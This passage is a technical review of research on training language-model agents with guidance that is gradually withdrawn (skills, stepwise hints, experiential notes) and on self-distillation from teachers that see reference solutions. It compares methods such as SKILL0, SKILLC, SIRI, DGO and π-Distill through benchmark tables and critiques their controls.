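Withdrawing the skills was not enough by itself. With randomly chosen files, the agent finished 16 points below the control and well below the 78.2% reached by AgentOCR, a comparable method without skills. This result is odd because the published procedure ends with a stage in which the agent sees no skills. A third of the training should therefore have rewarded success without them, yet the agent still did much better with them.

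The five-stage schedule almost eliminated the dependence gap, but only because the agent did badly both with and without guidance. Its unaided success was 7.8 points below the control's. Lu and colleagues argue mathematically that smaller reductions keep training stable, which would favour more stages, but their five-stage run did much worse than their three-stage run. Measuring each file's benefit every 20 steps instead of every 10 also lowered unaided success, from 87.9% to 78.1%, about the same as the control. If each figure comes from a single training run, chance may explain some of these differences.

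Other tests give mixed support. With no skills in its prompt, the 3-billion-parameter SKILL0 agent beat AgentOCR by 10.1 points on WebShop, a simulation of online shopping. It also led by an average of 6.6 points on seven sets of search questions, but most of that lead came from Bamboogle, where its accuracy was 63.7% and AgentOCR's was 24.0%. On the other six sets, its average lead was 1.0 point, and ordinary GRPO with a text prompt did slightly better than SKILL0.

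### Comparing attempts with and without skills

SKILL0 measures whether skills help, but uses the result only to choose files. All the attempts that GRPO compares at any one time still have the same prompt. SKILLC, the method of Lin and colleagues, instead divides the eight attempts at a task between prompts with and without the skill, and uses the difference in the update itself. Each attempt's advantage is

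A = (score relative to the whole batch) + 0.4 × (score relative to attempts with the same prompt ± C).

Both scores use the same formula as GRPO's advantage. The correction C grows with the measured benefit of the skill and is zero if the skill doesn't help. The method adds C for attempts without the skill and subtracts C for attempts with the skill.

Suppose three of four attempts succeed with the skill and one of four succeeds without it. If C is 0.5 and half of the attempts in the whole batch succeed, the advantages are:

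| Attempt | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | +1.89 | −1.03 |
| With the skill | +1.03 | −1.89 |

Ordinary GRPO on the combined group would give every success +1 and every failure −1. SKILLC gives an unaided success almost twice the weight of an aided one. The extra weight comes partly from C and partly from comparing the unaided success with other unaided attempts, most of which failed. C also slightly reduces the penalty for unaided failures. As the benefit of the skill shrinks, C approaches zero and fewer attempts include the skill. Once the benefit on validation tasks turns negative, SKILLC removes the skill permanently.

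Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld to compare SKILLC with SKILL0 and GiGPO, a method that uses no skills. All the results are for 7-billion-parameter models with no skills in the prompt.

| Task | SKILL0 | SKILLC | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 100.0% | 88.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 84.6% | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Clean an object | 91.1% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
| Heat an object | 84.2% | 94.7% | 83.7% |
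| Cool an object | 88.9% | 100.0% | 89.3% |
| Move two objects | 55.5% | 88.9% | 79.2% |
| All tasks | 85.9% | 90.6% | 90.8% |

SKILLC beat SKILL0 by 4.7 points overall, with the largest gain on moving two objects. But it scored 11.5 points lower than SKILL0 on moving one object and 6.0 points lower on examining objects. Lin and colleagues suggest that when an agent already does well at a task, attempts with and without the skill differ too little to guide training, and the method may remove the skill too soon.

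SKILLC's overall lead over SKILL0 is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues reported 89.8% for their own 7-billion-parameter agent, only 0.8 points below SKILLC. They used a version of the model that takes images, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Lin and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Success fell from 90.6% to 87.3% when all the attempts at a task had the same prompt, but only to 89.5% when skills stayed available throughout training. Keeping skills may therefore do little harm if every update also includes unaided attempts, at least when the method gives those attempts extra credit.

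### What did the skills add?

GiGPO matched SKILLC on ALFWorld without using any skills. On WebShop, GiGPO succeeded on 72.8% of tasks and SKILLC on 74.0%. GiGPO finds situations that occur in several attempts at the same task and compares the actions the agent took there. Unlike GRPO, it gives individual steps their own credit.

SKILLC scored 13 points higher on ALFWorld than GRPO, the algorithm it builds on, which reached 77.6%. Each step took 26% longer than with GRPO early in training and 21% longer near the end. The comparison with GiGPO suggests that better credit assignment for individual steps can improve results as much as skills do. It doesn't show whether adding skills to GiGPO would help, because SKILLC and GiGPO differ both in their use of skills and in how they assign credit to steps.

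SIRI answers this more directly because it adds skills to GiGPO. The agent first trains without skills, then writes its own by summarising its successful attempts. It tries each task with and without these skills, and the method removes those that repeatedly lower success. In the final distillation phase, the agent learns to take the useful actions without the skills in its prompt, but it is not trained to copy the reasoning written around those actions.

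He and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter agent on WebShop before and after this last phase.

| Agent | Skills in the prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | No | 72.8% |
| SIRI before the last phase | Yes | 80.5% |
| SIRI before the last phase | No | 71.9% |
| SIRI after the last phase | No | 81.3% |

Before SIRI's last phase, its entire advantage over GiGPO depended on having skills in the prompt. Half of the attempts in the skill-testing phase were made without skills, so unaided practice alone did not transfer the gain. This may be partly because SIRI scored attempts with and without skills together. Combined scoring also held back unaided attempts in the ADHint experiments and lowered success by 2.2 points in SKILLC.

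After the last phase, the unaided agent did as well as the earlier agent had done with skills. That phase also included more reinforcement learning, so distillation may not account for all of the gain. He and colleagues used one random seed, and their scores are consistent with a test of 128 tasks. On a test that size, the rise from 71.9% to 81.3% is 12 tasks, and its 95% margin of error is about 10 points if we treat the two tests as independent. On ALFWorld, SIRI reached 93.0%, which is 2.2 points above GiGPO, or about three tasks.

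### Removing the least useful steps first

In mathematics, guidance can be withdrawn one solution step at a time. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate each step from 1 to 5 for novelty, difficulty and importance to the rest of the solution. The hardest training problems start with the three highest-rated steps as a hint, somewhat easier ones with the single highest-rated step, and the easiest with no hint. Each problem loses its lowest-rated remaining step after every second time it comes up in training, so a problem that starts with three steps has no hint after it has come up six times.

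One of their examples shows why the choice of step matters. A farmer has C chickens, R rabbits and G geese. At night the chickens hide their heads and the geese stand on one foot. The number of visible feet minus the number of visible heads is the same by day and by night, and 56 feet are visible by day. How many heads are visible at night?

By day the difference is C + 3R + G, and at night it is 2C + 3R. Setting them equal gives G = C. The 56 feet then give 4C + 4R = 56, so C + R = 14, and the number of visible heads, R + G, is also 14.

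The model failed all 16 attempts without a hint. It succeeded 6.2% of the time with the first three steps, which only set up the two differences, and 28.1% of the time with G = C alone. The full three-step hint raised this to 43.8%, but it included C + R = 14, and 14 is also the answer. Choosing steps by their ratings can therefore favor one that gives the answer away.

On Nemotron-1.5B, the unaided averages across six sets of mathematics problems were:

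| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.5% |
| Fixed hints | 60.8% |
| Hints withdrawn step by step | 62.6% |

Withdrawing the hints improved all six scores, but the model with fixed hints still gained 5.3 points, compared with 7.1 with withdrawal. Withdrawal mattered much more in SKILL0, where constant support left the agent worse than the control. The choice of hint mattered more than its withdrawal. Using the first half of each solution instead of the highest-rated steps lowered the average to 56.5%, and choosing steps at random lowered it to 58.7%.

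The experiment does not show how much the hints contributed on this model, because the row labelled "no hints" contains the scores of the untrained model, not of one trained on the same problems without hints. Fang and colleagues do report a GRPO control for a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Its average rose from 53.4% to 58.8% with GRPO and to 62.9% with their method, so hints contributed 4.1 points.

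They also damaged the hints deliberately when training Nemotron-1.5B:

| Hints during training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.5% | 91.3% |
| Half corrupted | 52.8% | 90.3% |
| Lowest-rated steps | 51.2% | 89.4% |
| Random ratings | 50.8% | 88.6% |
| Contradictory | 50.6% | 88.9% |
| Untrained model | 44.0% | 88.5% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust because a model that follows a bad hint to a wrong answer gets no reward. But training on well-chosen problems may instead produce most of the AIME gain, whatever the hints contain, especially since they are soon removed. A 1.5-billion-parameter control trained without hints would distinguish these explanations. If this control also scored about 51% on AIME, contradictory hints would be harmless, but correct hints would add only about 4 points.

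### Reducing guidance without removing it

*Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DGO, a method for training a model to work well both with and without help. DGO collects short notes from past attempts, each describing a situation and what to do or avoid in it. The share of problems that come with notes falls from 100% in the first round of training to 50% in the second and 25% in the third and last.

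Between rounds, the model rewrites its successful guided solutions to remove any mention of the notes. Supervised fine-tuning then restarts from the original model, on an equal mix of rewritten and guided solutions. The next round of reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model.

The table gives average accuracy on six tests, four of them in mathematics.

| Starting model | GRPO, unaided | DGO, unaided | DGO, aided |
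|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.36% | 30.34% | 36.51% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.14% | 32.41% | 39.38% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 36.45% | 38.04% | 44.78% |

For the smallest model, DGO added only 1.0 point to unaided accuracy, while the aided score was another 6.2 points higher. In the aided test, the model worked on each problem for up to five rounds, and a second model summarised each round's attempts into notes for the next. The 6.2 points therefore combine the effects of stored notes, extra attempts and help from a second model.

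DGO also made the model better at using notes. On the 2024 AIME, notes from earlier attempts at the same problem raised the smallest DGO model's accuracy by a relative 28.3%, compared with 14.7% for the GRPO model. Notes from unrelated problems hurt the DGO model less than the GRPO model.

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of reducing guidance over the first two rounds. With the reduction, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.47% unaided and 35.68% aided. Without it, the averages were 25.76% and 32.92%. Reducing guidance improved both scores, but the gap between them was 7.2 points either way, so the model was no less dependent on guidance by this measure.

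### How many attempts should have no hint?

*Mitigating Distribution Sharpening in Math RLVR* (Xie, Lin and Yang, 2026) combined shrinking hints with unaided attempts from the start. A large teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, writes a correct solution to each problem in the student's style, using several of the student's attempts as templates. During training, the student gets the opening of this solution as a hint.

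The method sorts problems into 100 groups by the length of the teacher's solution, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions. In each group, the hint starts as 90% of the solution. Whenever the average accuracy of the group's hinted attempts reaches about 64%, its hint shrinks by 5 percentage points. Separately, each time a problem comes up, there is a fixed probability that none of its attempts will include a hint.

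Xie and colleagues varied this probability with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table averages their results on the AIME from 2024, 2025 and 2026, without hints.

| Probability of no hint | Pass@1 | Pass@2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% | 68.9% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| 75% | 9.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% (control) | 8.2% | 65.6% |

Pass@1 was lower than in the control when hints shrank but no unaided attempts were guaranteed. A group that never reached the accuracy threshold would then keep its hints to the end, so the model might never practise its hardest problems without hints. Leaving out the hint three times in four gave the best result.

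Hints made far more problems usable for training. In the control, the model never solved 39.7% of the training problems. Among the problems that received hints, fewer than 5% remained unsolved. But the starting model already had a pass@2048 of 70.0%, so even the best version barely increased the range of problems the model could solve at all.

On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training greatly reduced that range, though less so with hints. Average pass@2048 fell from 65.6% to 28.9% in the control and to 35.6% with hints.

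Writing the hints in the student's style had almost no effect on pass@1 for Qwen, which scored 9.6% with ordinary teacher solutions. Its pass@2048 was 6.6 points higher with the student's style, or about two problems on each 30-problem test. For Llama, the effect on pass@2048 differed from test to test.

### Fixed timetables and measured progress

A fixed schedule for removing hints can be too fast for hard problems and too slow for easy ones. Xie and colleagues tried shortening every hint at the same rate, regardless of the model's progress. Hard problems lost their hints too early, the share of unsolved problems rose again, and test scores stopped improving. Adjusting hint length separately for each group of problems avoided this.

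Finer control of hint length brought no clear further benefit. A version that searched for the shortest useful hint for each problem, under a length limit that fell during training, averaged 9.5% pass@1, compared with 9.8% for the grouped schedule. Early in training, it also had to generate attempts for 2.7 times as many candidate problems per update.

In SKILLC, too, the timing of withdrawal mattered less than the paired attempts. The full method reached 90.6% success by adjusting the share of attempts that included a skill to the skill's measured benefit. Fixing that share at half for each task with an active skill lowered success only to 89.8%. Replacing the measured benefit with a constant throughout the method lowered it to 88.9%. The most harmful change to the controller was starting with a high estimate of the skills' benefit, which delayed their withdrawal and lowered success to 87.1%.

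## Can a teacher that sees the solution train a student that does not?

In on-policy self-distillation, the student's prompt never includes the solution, so the student cannot learn to rely on reading it. But the teacher uses the solution to correct every token of the student's answer, and the student may learn to act as if it had seen the solution too. Such teachers have improved small models considerably on agent tasks. In mathematics, the gains are often as large when the teacher has no solution, and models that already reason at length can get worse.

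### One correction for every token

Let x be a problem, s its reference solution and y the answer that the student writes from x alone. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student that also sees s, scores every token of y. Training reduces the loss

L = (1/n) Σₜ D(T(· | x, s, hₜ) ‖ S(· | x, hₜ)),

where n is the number of tokens in y, hₜ is the part of y before position t, T and S are the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities, and D is the KL divergence.

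Suppose the student has written "x = a" in the geometry problem. As before, the teacher gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and "−" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. A model computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of D with respect to a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.4 for "+" and +0.4 for "−". Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of "+" and lowers that of "−". Training adjusts the scores in the same way at every position, whether or not the final answer is correct.

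The teacher can score all positions at once because the answer already exists. According to Robert and Qader, the original method needed one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight of up to 16,000 for GRPO. The saving in computation is smaller than the difference in tokens, since at equal budgets one update of Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

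### The imitation gap

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, equally often the left and the right. The teacher knows which door it is and always opens it. The student sees two identical doors. If it opens the left door with probability p, its average loss from copying the teacher is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = ½. The teacher is always right, while the student that copies it as well as possible is right half the time. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this mismatch the *imitation gap*. They prove that such a student learns the average of the teacher's choices over all the situations that the student cannot tell apart.

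With two doors, an uninformed student can do no better than guess. Imitation harms the student when there is a better option than guessing that the teacher never needs. One of Weihs and colleagues' examples has four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 for entering a fixed code, which an agent can discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the others each give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it immediately. The student learns to pick among those three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never practises the code.

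A student can fail to learn to search in the same way. An agent that doesn't know which end of a corridor holds its goal should walk to one end, look, and turn back if necessary. A teacher that knows where the goal is walks straight to it. The student never sees an example of searching, so it wanders left and right at random until an end comes into view.

*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a similar gap for models that read images. The relevant evidence made up a median of 1.1% of the student's image tokens and 68% of the teacher's. Giving the untrained model the teacher's view raised its accuracy on forced-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%, but copying the teacher's answers does not show a student how to get that view.

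Mathematics is different in principle, because the problem determines the answer. A student with enough computation could work out y = −2/(x − 2) and match a teacher that had read the solution. In practice, the teacher scores each token as it appears in the student's answer, and the student may not have worked out enough by that point. If the student has only just placed A and B, the teacher can already favour the steps that lead to the right curve, while the student has to guess which steps those are. A solution also contains choices that the problem leaves open, such as calling the parameter a instead of t, and the student can learn only how common each choice is.

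Reasoning cannot reveal facts that are missing from the prompt, such as a customer's order number, although an agent may be able to look them up.

### Training the teacher too

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents with privileged information in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. Companies often hide their best models' reasoning but show the actions, so the researchers collected successful runs from a large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and kept only the actions. They then gave a small model, acting as the teacher, one of three kinds of help: the large model's tool calls with their arguments, only the tool names, or a hint the small model wrote after reading the run.

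Their method, π-Distill, uses the same weights for the teacher, which has this help, and the student, which does not. The teacher makes the attempts, and training maximises

α × (teacher objective) + (1 − α) × (student objective).

The teacher objective rewards success and penalises actions that are improbable under the student, so its purpose is similar to that of the reliance penalty in HiLL. The student objective makes the teacher's successful attempts more probable without the help, as SIRI's last phase does for useful actions.

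Penaloza and colleagues also tested a form of on-policy self-distillation that rewards the student for success and penalises it for departing from a teacher that sees privileged information. Without that information the penalty would be zero, so ordinary reinforcement learning is the matched control.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without help. TravelPlanner tests trip planning, and τ-Bench simulates customer service. The τ-Bench models were trained only on retail tasks, so the airline tasks were new to them.

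| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail | τ-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the large model's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| Self-distillation with rewards | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, α = 0 (student objective only) | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
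| π-Distill, α = 1 (teacher objective only) | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

Self-distillation with privileged information beat its control by 10.0 points on TravelPlanner and 3.4 on retail tasks. π-Distill did better still, and it also beat training on the large model's full reasoning, though by at most 2 points on retail tasks. With Qwen3-4B, π-Distill and full-reasoning training were closer, and two of the three versions of π-Distill were slightly behind on retail tasks. The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best three consecutive checkpoints and the most successful kind of privileged information. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so differences there are unreliable.

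With α = 1, the student is not trained directly but still improves because it shares the teacher's weights. PrefixRL's back-generalisation works in a similar way. Training with α = 1 did badly when the help barely changed the model's behaviour, because the teacher learned to ignore it. Training only the student worked well when aided and unaided behaviour were already close, but poorly on TravelPlanner when the help initially lowered Qwen3-8B's score and the teacher had no direct training in using it. The mixture with α = 0.5 came last in only one of 16 comparisons.

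### From the solution to the student

In October 2026, Qiu and Agarwal published an audit of self-distillation in mathematics. They trained with only the loss above, without rewards for correct answers. They divided the process into four stages: *source*, whether the teacher can use the solution; *encoding*, whether the teacher's token probabilities provide useful guidance; *transmission*, whether the student learns from them; and *expression*, whether the student uses what it learned when it works alone.

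The table gives results from the first two stages. The hard problems are ones that the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts.

| Test of the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves hard problems, without the solution | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Solves hard problems, with the solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Recovers from a student's error, without the solution | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
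| Recovers from a student's error, with the solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Success after the student's preferred continuation | 57.4% | 73.7% | 80.5% |
| Success after the informed teacher's preferred continuation | 63.1% | 74.3% | 79.3% |

The teachers clearly used the solutions, although a third of the improvements on hard problems closely reproduced the supplied text. They were much worse at recognising mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal asked whether partial answers were correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the answers that contained an error. The two larger models flagged more without the solution. Some of the failures are formatting problems, because the analysis counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, but a teacher can evidently finish a problem correctly without noticing where the student went wrong.

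Seeing the solution changed the teacher's token probabilities in every setting, but the teacher did not consistently disagree more with wrong answers than with right ones. In another test, the student generated four possible continuations from a point just before it had made an error. Choosing the continuation that the informed teacher favoured most, relative to the student, reliably helped only the smallest model.

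To test transmission from teacher to student, Qiu and Agarwal trained students for about 16 passes through problems the students had failed 12 times. Without thinking mode, pass@8 on these problems rose by 25 to 48 points. On a smaller set, where two other models had confirmed 16 failures out of 16, the trained students still succeeded in only 3.2% to 7.2% of attempts without thinking mode, compared with 61.7% to 78.2% with it.

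They then compared teachers with and without the solution. The students answered with thinking mode off, and both kinds of teacher scored those answers with it on. After 100 updates, the students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher on five competitions, by 1.36 points at 1.7B, 15.21 at 4B and 8.60 at 8B. The 1.7B difference is compatible with zero. The solution seemed to help early on, since students whose teachers saw it led by 1 to 2 points after 20 updates.

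The expression stage was a small pilot with the two larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol marked the errors in wrong answers, and the teacher wrote corrections using the solution. Training made the students better at predicting corrections for new problems, but they recovered from errors less often than students trained by ordinary self-distillation. Training only on corrections also lowered accuracy on the five competitions by 7.25 points for the 4B model and 2.42 for the 8B model. The recovery test had at most 25 problems, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, which left little room for improvement.

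### Does the gain come from thinking mode?

Qiu and Agarwal argue that the students mostly learned to do without thinking mode some of what the same model could already do in thinking mode. They call this *reasoning arbitrage*. Thinking mode changes the teacher's token probabilities, so a student can learn from the teacher even when the teacher sees only the problem. When teacher and student used the same mode, self-distillation from a teacher that saw the solution produced no lasting gain.

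Zhang and colleagues' experiments partly support this. Their teachers also used thinking mode while the students answered directly, which may explain why most of Qwen3-1.7B's gain did not require giving the teacher a solution. Even a teacher given the answer to a different problem improved the student by 1.7 points over the starting model. Students improved most on problems that the starting model had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. However, Zhang and colleagues tested their students in thinking mode, so the students had improved at more than imitating that mode. A difference in modes also cannot explain the early 2-point advantage of full traces in SmolLM3-3B, because the control's teacher used thinking mode too.

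A stronger challenge comes from Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*. They turned thinking mode off for both teacher and student in Qwen3-4B and 8B, and accuracy still rose. The solution did not have to match the problem. Qwen3-8B went from 28.5% to 45.0% on the 2024 AIME when its teacher saw the right solutions, and to 55.8% when the teacher saw solutions to other problems. With Qwen3-4B, they tried many kinds of context:

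| What the teacher sees besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its solution | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| That algebra solution with an error added | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
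| Its final answer only | 18.7% | 17.9% | 9.2% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| *Untrained model* | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |

The teacher worked better when given a flawed solution to an unrelated problem than when given the correct solution, so it was not passing on the steps of the derivation. However, each row comes from a single training run. The collapse without extra context is also strange, because a teacher identical to the student should have left the student unchanged. Small differences in the prompts or in the numerical calculations may have grown during training.

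*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a cap in the loss. Many implementations apply this cap to each token's term in the KL divergence to keep training stable. A term above the cap is constant, so it doesn't affect the update.

In the example with "x = a", the term for "+" is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) = 0.53, and the term for "−" is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = −0.16. A cap of 0.05 removes the "+" term from the update. The loss can then fall only if the student makes "−" more probable, even though the teacher gives "+" a probability of 0.9. He and colleagues prove that the update is the same as if the teacher had given "+" a probability of 0.45 and "−" a probability of 0.55.

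In these experiments, all run without thinking mode, removing the cap brought students closer to the teacher but made them worse. Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the cap, students moved away from the teacher, wrote more and usually improved. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its answers more than doubled in length.

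He and colleagues then deliberately pushed students away from their teachers. They trained each student towards probabilities proportional to S × (S/T)ⁿ, which favour tokens that the student rates as more probable than the teacher does. This raised accuracy far more than ordinary self-distillation did, and it worked nearly as well when the teacher was given irrelevant solutions. With n = 1, the answers grew until every one reached the 32,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to zero. The poor results with the 1 + 1 example may be a milder case of this, since those students' answers averaged 19,000 tokens, compared with about 7,000 for students whose teachers were given other mathematics problems.

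These large gains still fit the idea that self-distillation makes an existing ability easier to use. The table compares He and colleagues' best results on the 2024 AIME with the untrained models' scores in thinking mode. Those scores come from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026).

| Model and mode | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking mode off | 13.8% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
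| Pushed away from the teacher, thinking mode off | 41.0% | 67.1% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, thinking mode on | 50.2% | 72.7% | 75.8% |

None of the trained models did better than its untrained counterpart with thinking mode on. These gains could come from longer reasoning, whether the student learns it by copying a teacher in thinking mode or by moving away from a teacher that is overconfident about the answer.

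The cap cannot explain every result. He and colleagues set it at 10⁻⁷, while Qiu and Agarwal used 0.05, which preserves many more of the teacher's recommendations. Qiu and Agarwal also found that self-distillation with matching modes ended below the starting model even without a cap. The evidence for pushing students away comes from one training seed and one 30-problem test.

### Which context works best?

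If the details of a solution matter so little, a teacher might do as well with much less information. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to turn each reference solution into three shorter contexts: a named strategy, a way of viewing the problem that doesn't commit to a method, and the category of problem. The full solutions averaged 657 tokens and the shorter versions 18 to 39. The table shows accuracy averaged over two years of the AIME and one HMMT.

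| Teacher's context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| View of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| *Untrained model* | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, and the larger two with something more abstract. Perhaps a small model needs the detail to give useful guidance, while a larger one can fill it in without tying the student to one method. The differences are small, and each score comes from the best checkpoint for that test. But across three seeds, the view and the category also scored higher than the full solution at 4B and 8B.

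The best context varied by test. Across four other tests, three different contexts ranked first at least once at each model size. The full solution always changed the teacher's probabilities most but did not always produce the best student, so the size of the change is a poor predictor of how much a student will learn. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that supplying more of the reasoning did not steadily improve results. With Qwen3-1.7B, the gain over the starting model was 2.4 points for the answer alone, 3.1 for a polished solution and 2.4 for a complete trace.

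In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the teachers used thinking mode and the students did not. The main comparison has no teacher without extra context, so it shows which contexts worked better but can't separate the effect of the added context from the effect of thinking mode.

### Losing the habit of checking

A teacher that knows the answer has no reason to doubt or recheck its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 different amounts of help on 100 problems and counted its uses of ten words that express doubt or rechecking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

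| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its thinking block | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model had written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including its thinking block | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when the answers had been written without help, but fell to 20.2% when they had been written with the full solution. The answers written with the solution were also much shorter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expressions of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more targeted test, in which four models trained on their own reasoning with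 such expressions suppressed. All four did worse on the 2024 AIME, including a DeepSeek distillation the same size as the first model, which fell from 50% to 30%.

On-policy training had a similar effect. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a form of self-distillation that can show the teacher a correct solution or feedback such as an error message. When the teacher saw full solutions, the distilled model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%. To test the role of doubt directly, they ran GRPO and penalized the ten words, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm.

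Kaur and colleagues trained five thinking models by self-distillation with full solutions, and all five scored lower afterward. The drop in average score over three competitions ranged from 0.8 points for OLMo-7B-Think to 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. The student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when this teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. Both runs used the same student and the same training limit of 4,096 tokens, so showing the teacher the solution caused the drop.

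The teacher's token probabilities suggest how this happens. At one point in an answer that turned out to be correct, the student wrote "but" and reconsidered. The teacher with the solution assigned that word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. The student's use of "wait" fell from 3.9 to 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens after training with such a teacher, and to 3.8 after training with the teacher that saw only the problem.

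The harm depended on the output limit. At limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, students trained with solutions matched or beat the starting models. At 32,000 or more, they usually did worse because they stopped early, while the starting models made good use of the extra tokens.

Rechecking also matters less when the test resembles the training. Kim and colleagues point out that SDPO had beaten GRPO, with shorter answers, on a chemistry dataset with only six types of problem. When they used SDPO to train students on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, the students quickly scored well on those problems with answers up to eight times shorter, but did worse than the starting model on the 2024 AIME.

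Counting reconsideration words cannot establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that solutions lowered the probability of these words both when students trained on direct answers, which helped them, and when they trained on long thinking-mode answers, which hurt them. Reducing the loss on these words barely changed how often the students used them. A model can also reconsider a step without using any of the listed words.

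### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the teacher less information. When Kaur and colleagues gave it only the final answer, students stayed closer to their original performance at long token limits but gained less at short ones. Kim and colleagues removed the thinking block from solutions, which reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. They also found that the teacher should stay frozen. When its weights were slowly updated toward the student's, each model's growing confidence increased the other's, and accuracy fell further.

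Another option is to turn thinking mode off while the student trains and back on afterwards. Kaur and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B averaged 59.0% when trained this way and 53.2% when trained with thinking mode on. The untrained model scored 59.1%, so turning thinking mode off during training avoided the loss but produced no gain.

Purified OPSD, a method by Shen and colleagues, is meant to remove the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. It runs the frozen model a third time with only the solution in the prompt, discounts the predictions from that run, and keeps the target close to the predictions of the model given only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with thinking mode on for both teacher and student. After 100 updates, the three Qwen3 models were 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, while ordinary self-distillation left them 1.9 to 3.6 points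 below. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, Purified OPSD reached 58.5%, compared with 55.8% before training and 52.4% with the ordinary teacher. Because the teacher and student used the same mode, a teacher without the solution would have taught the student nothing, so these results are the clearest evidence in the audit that solutions can help.

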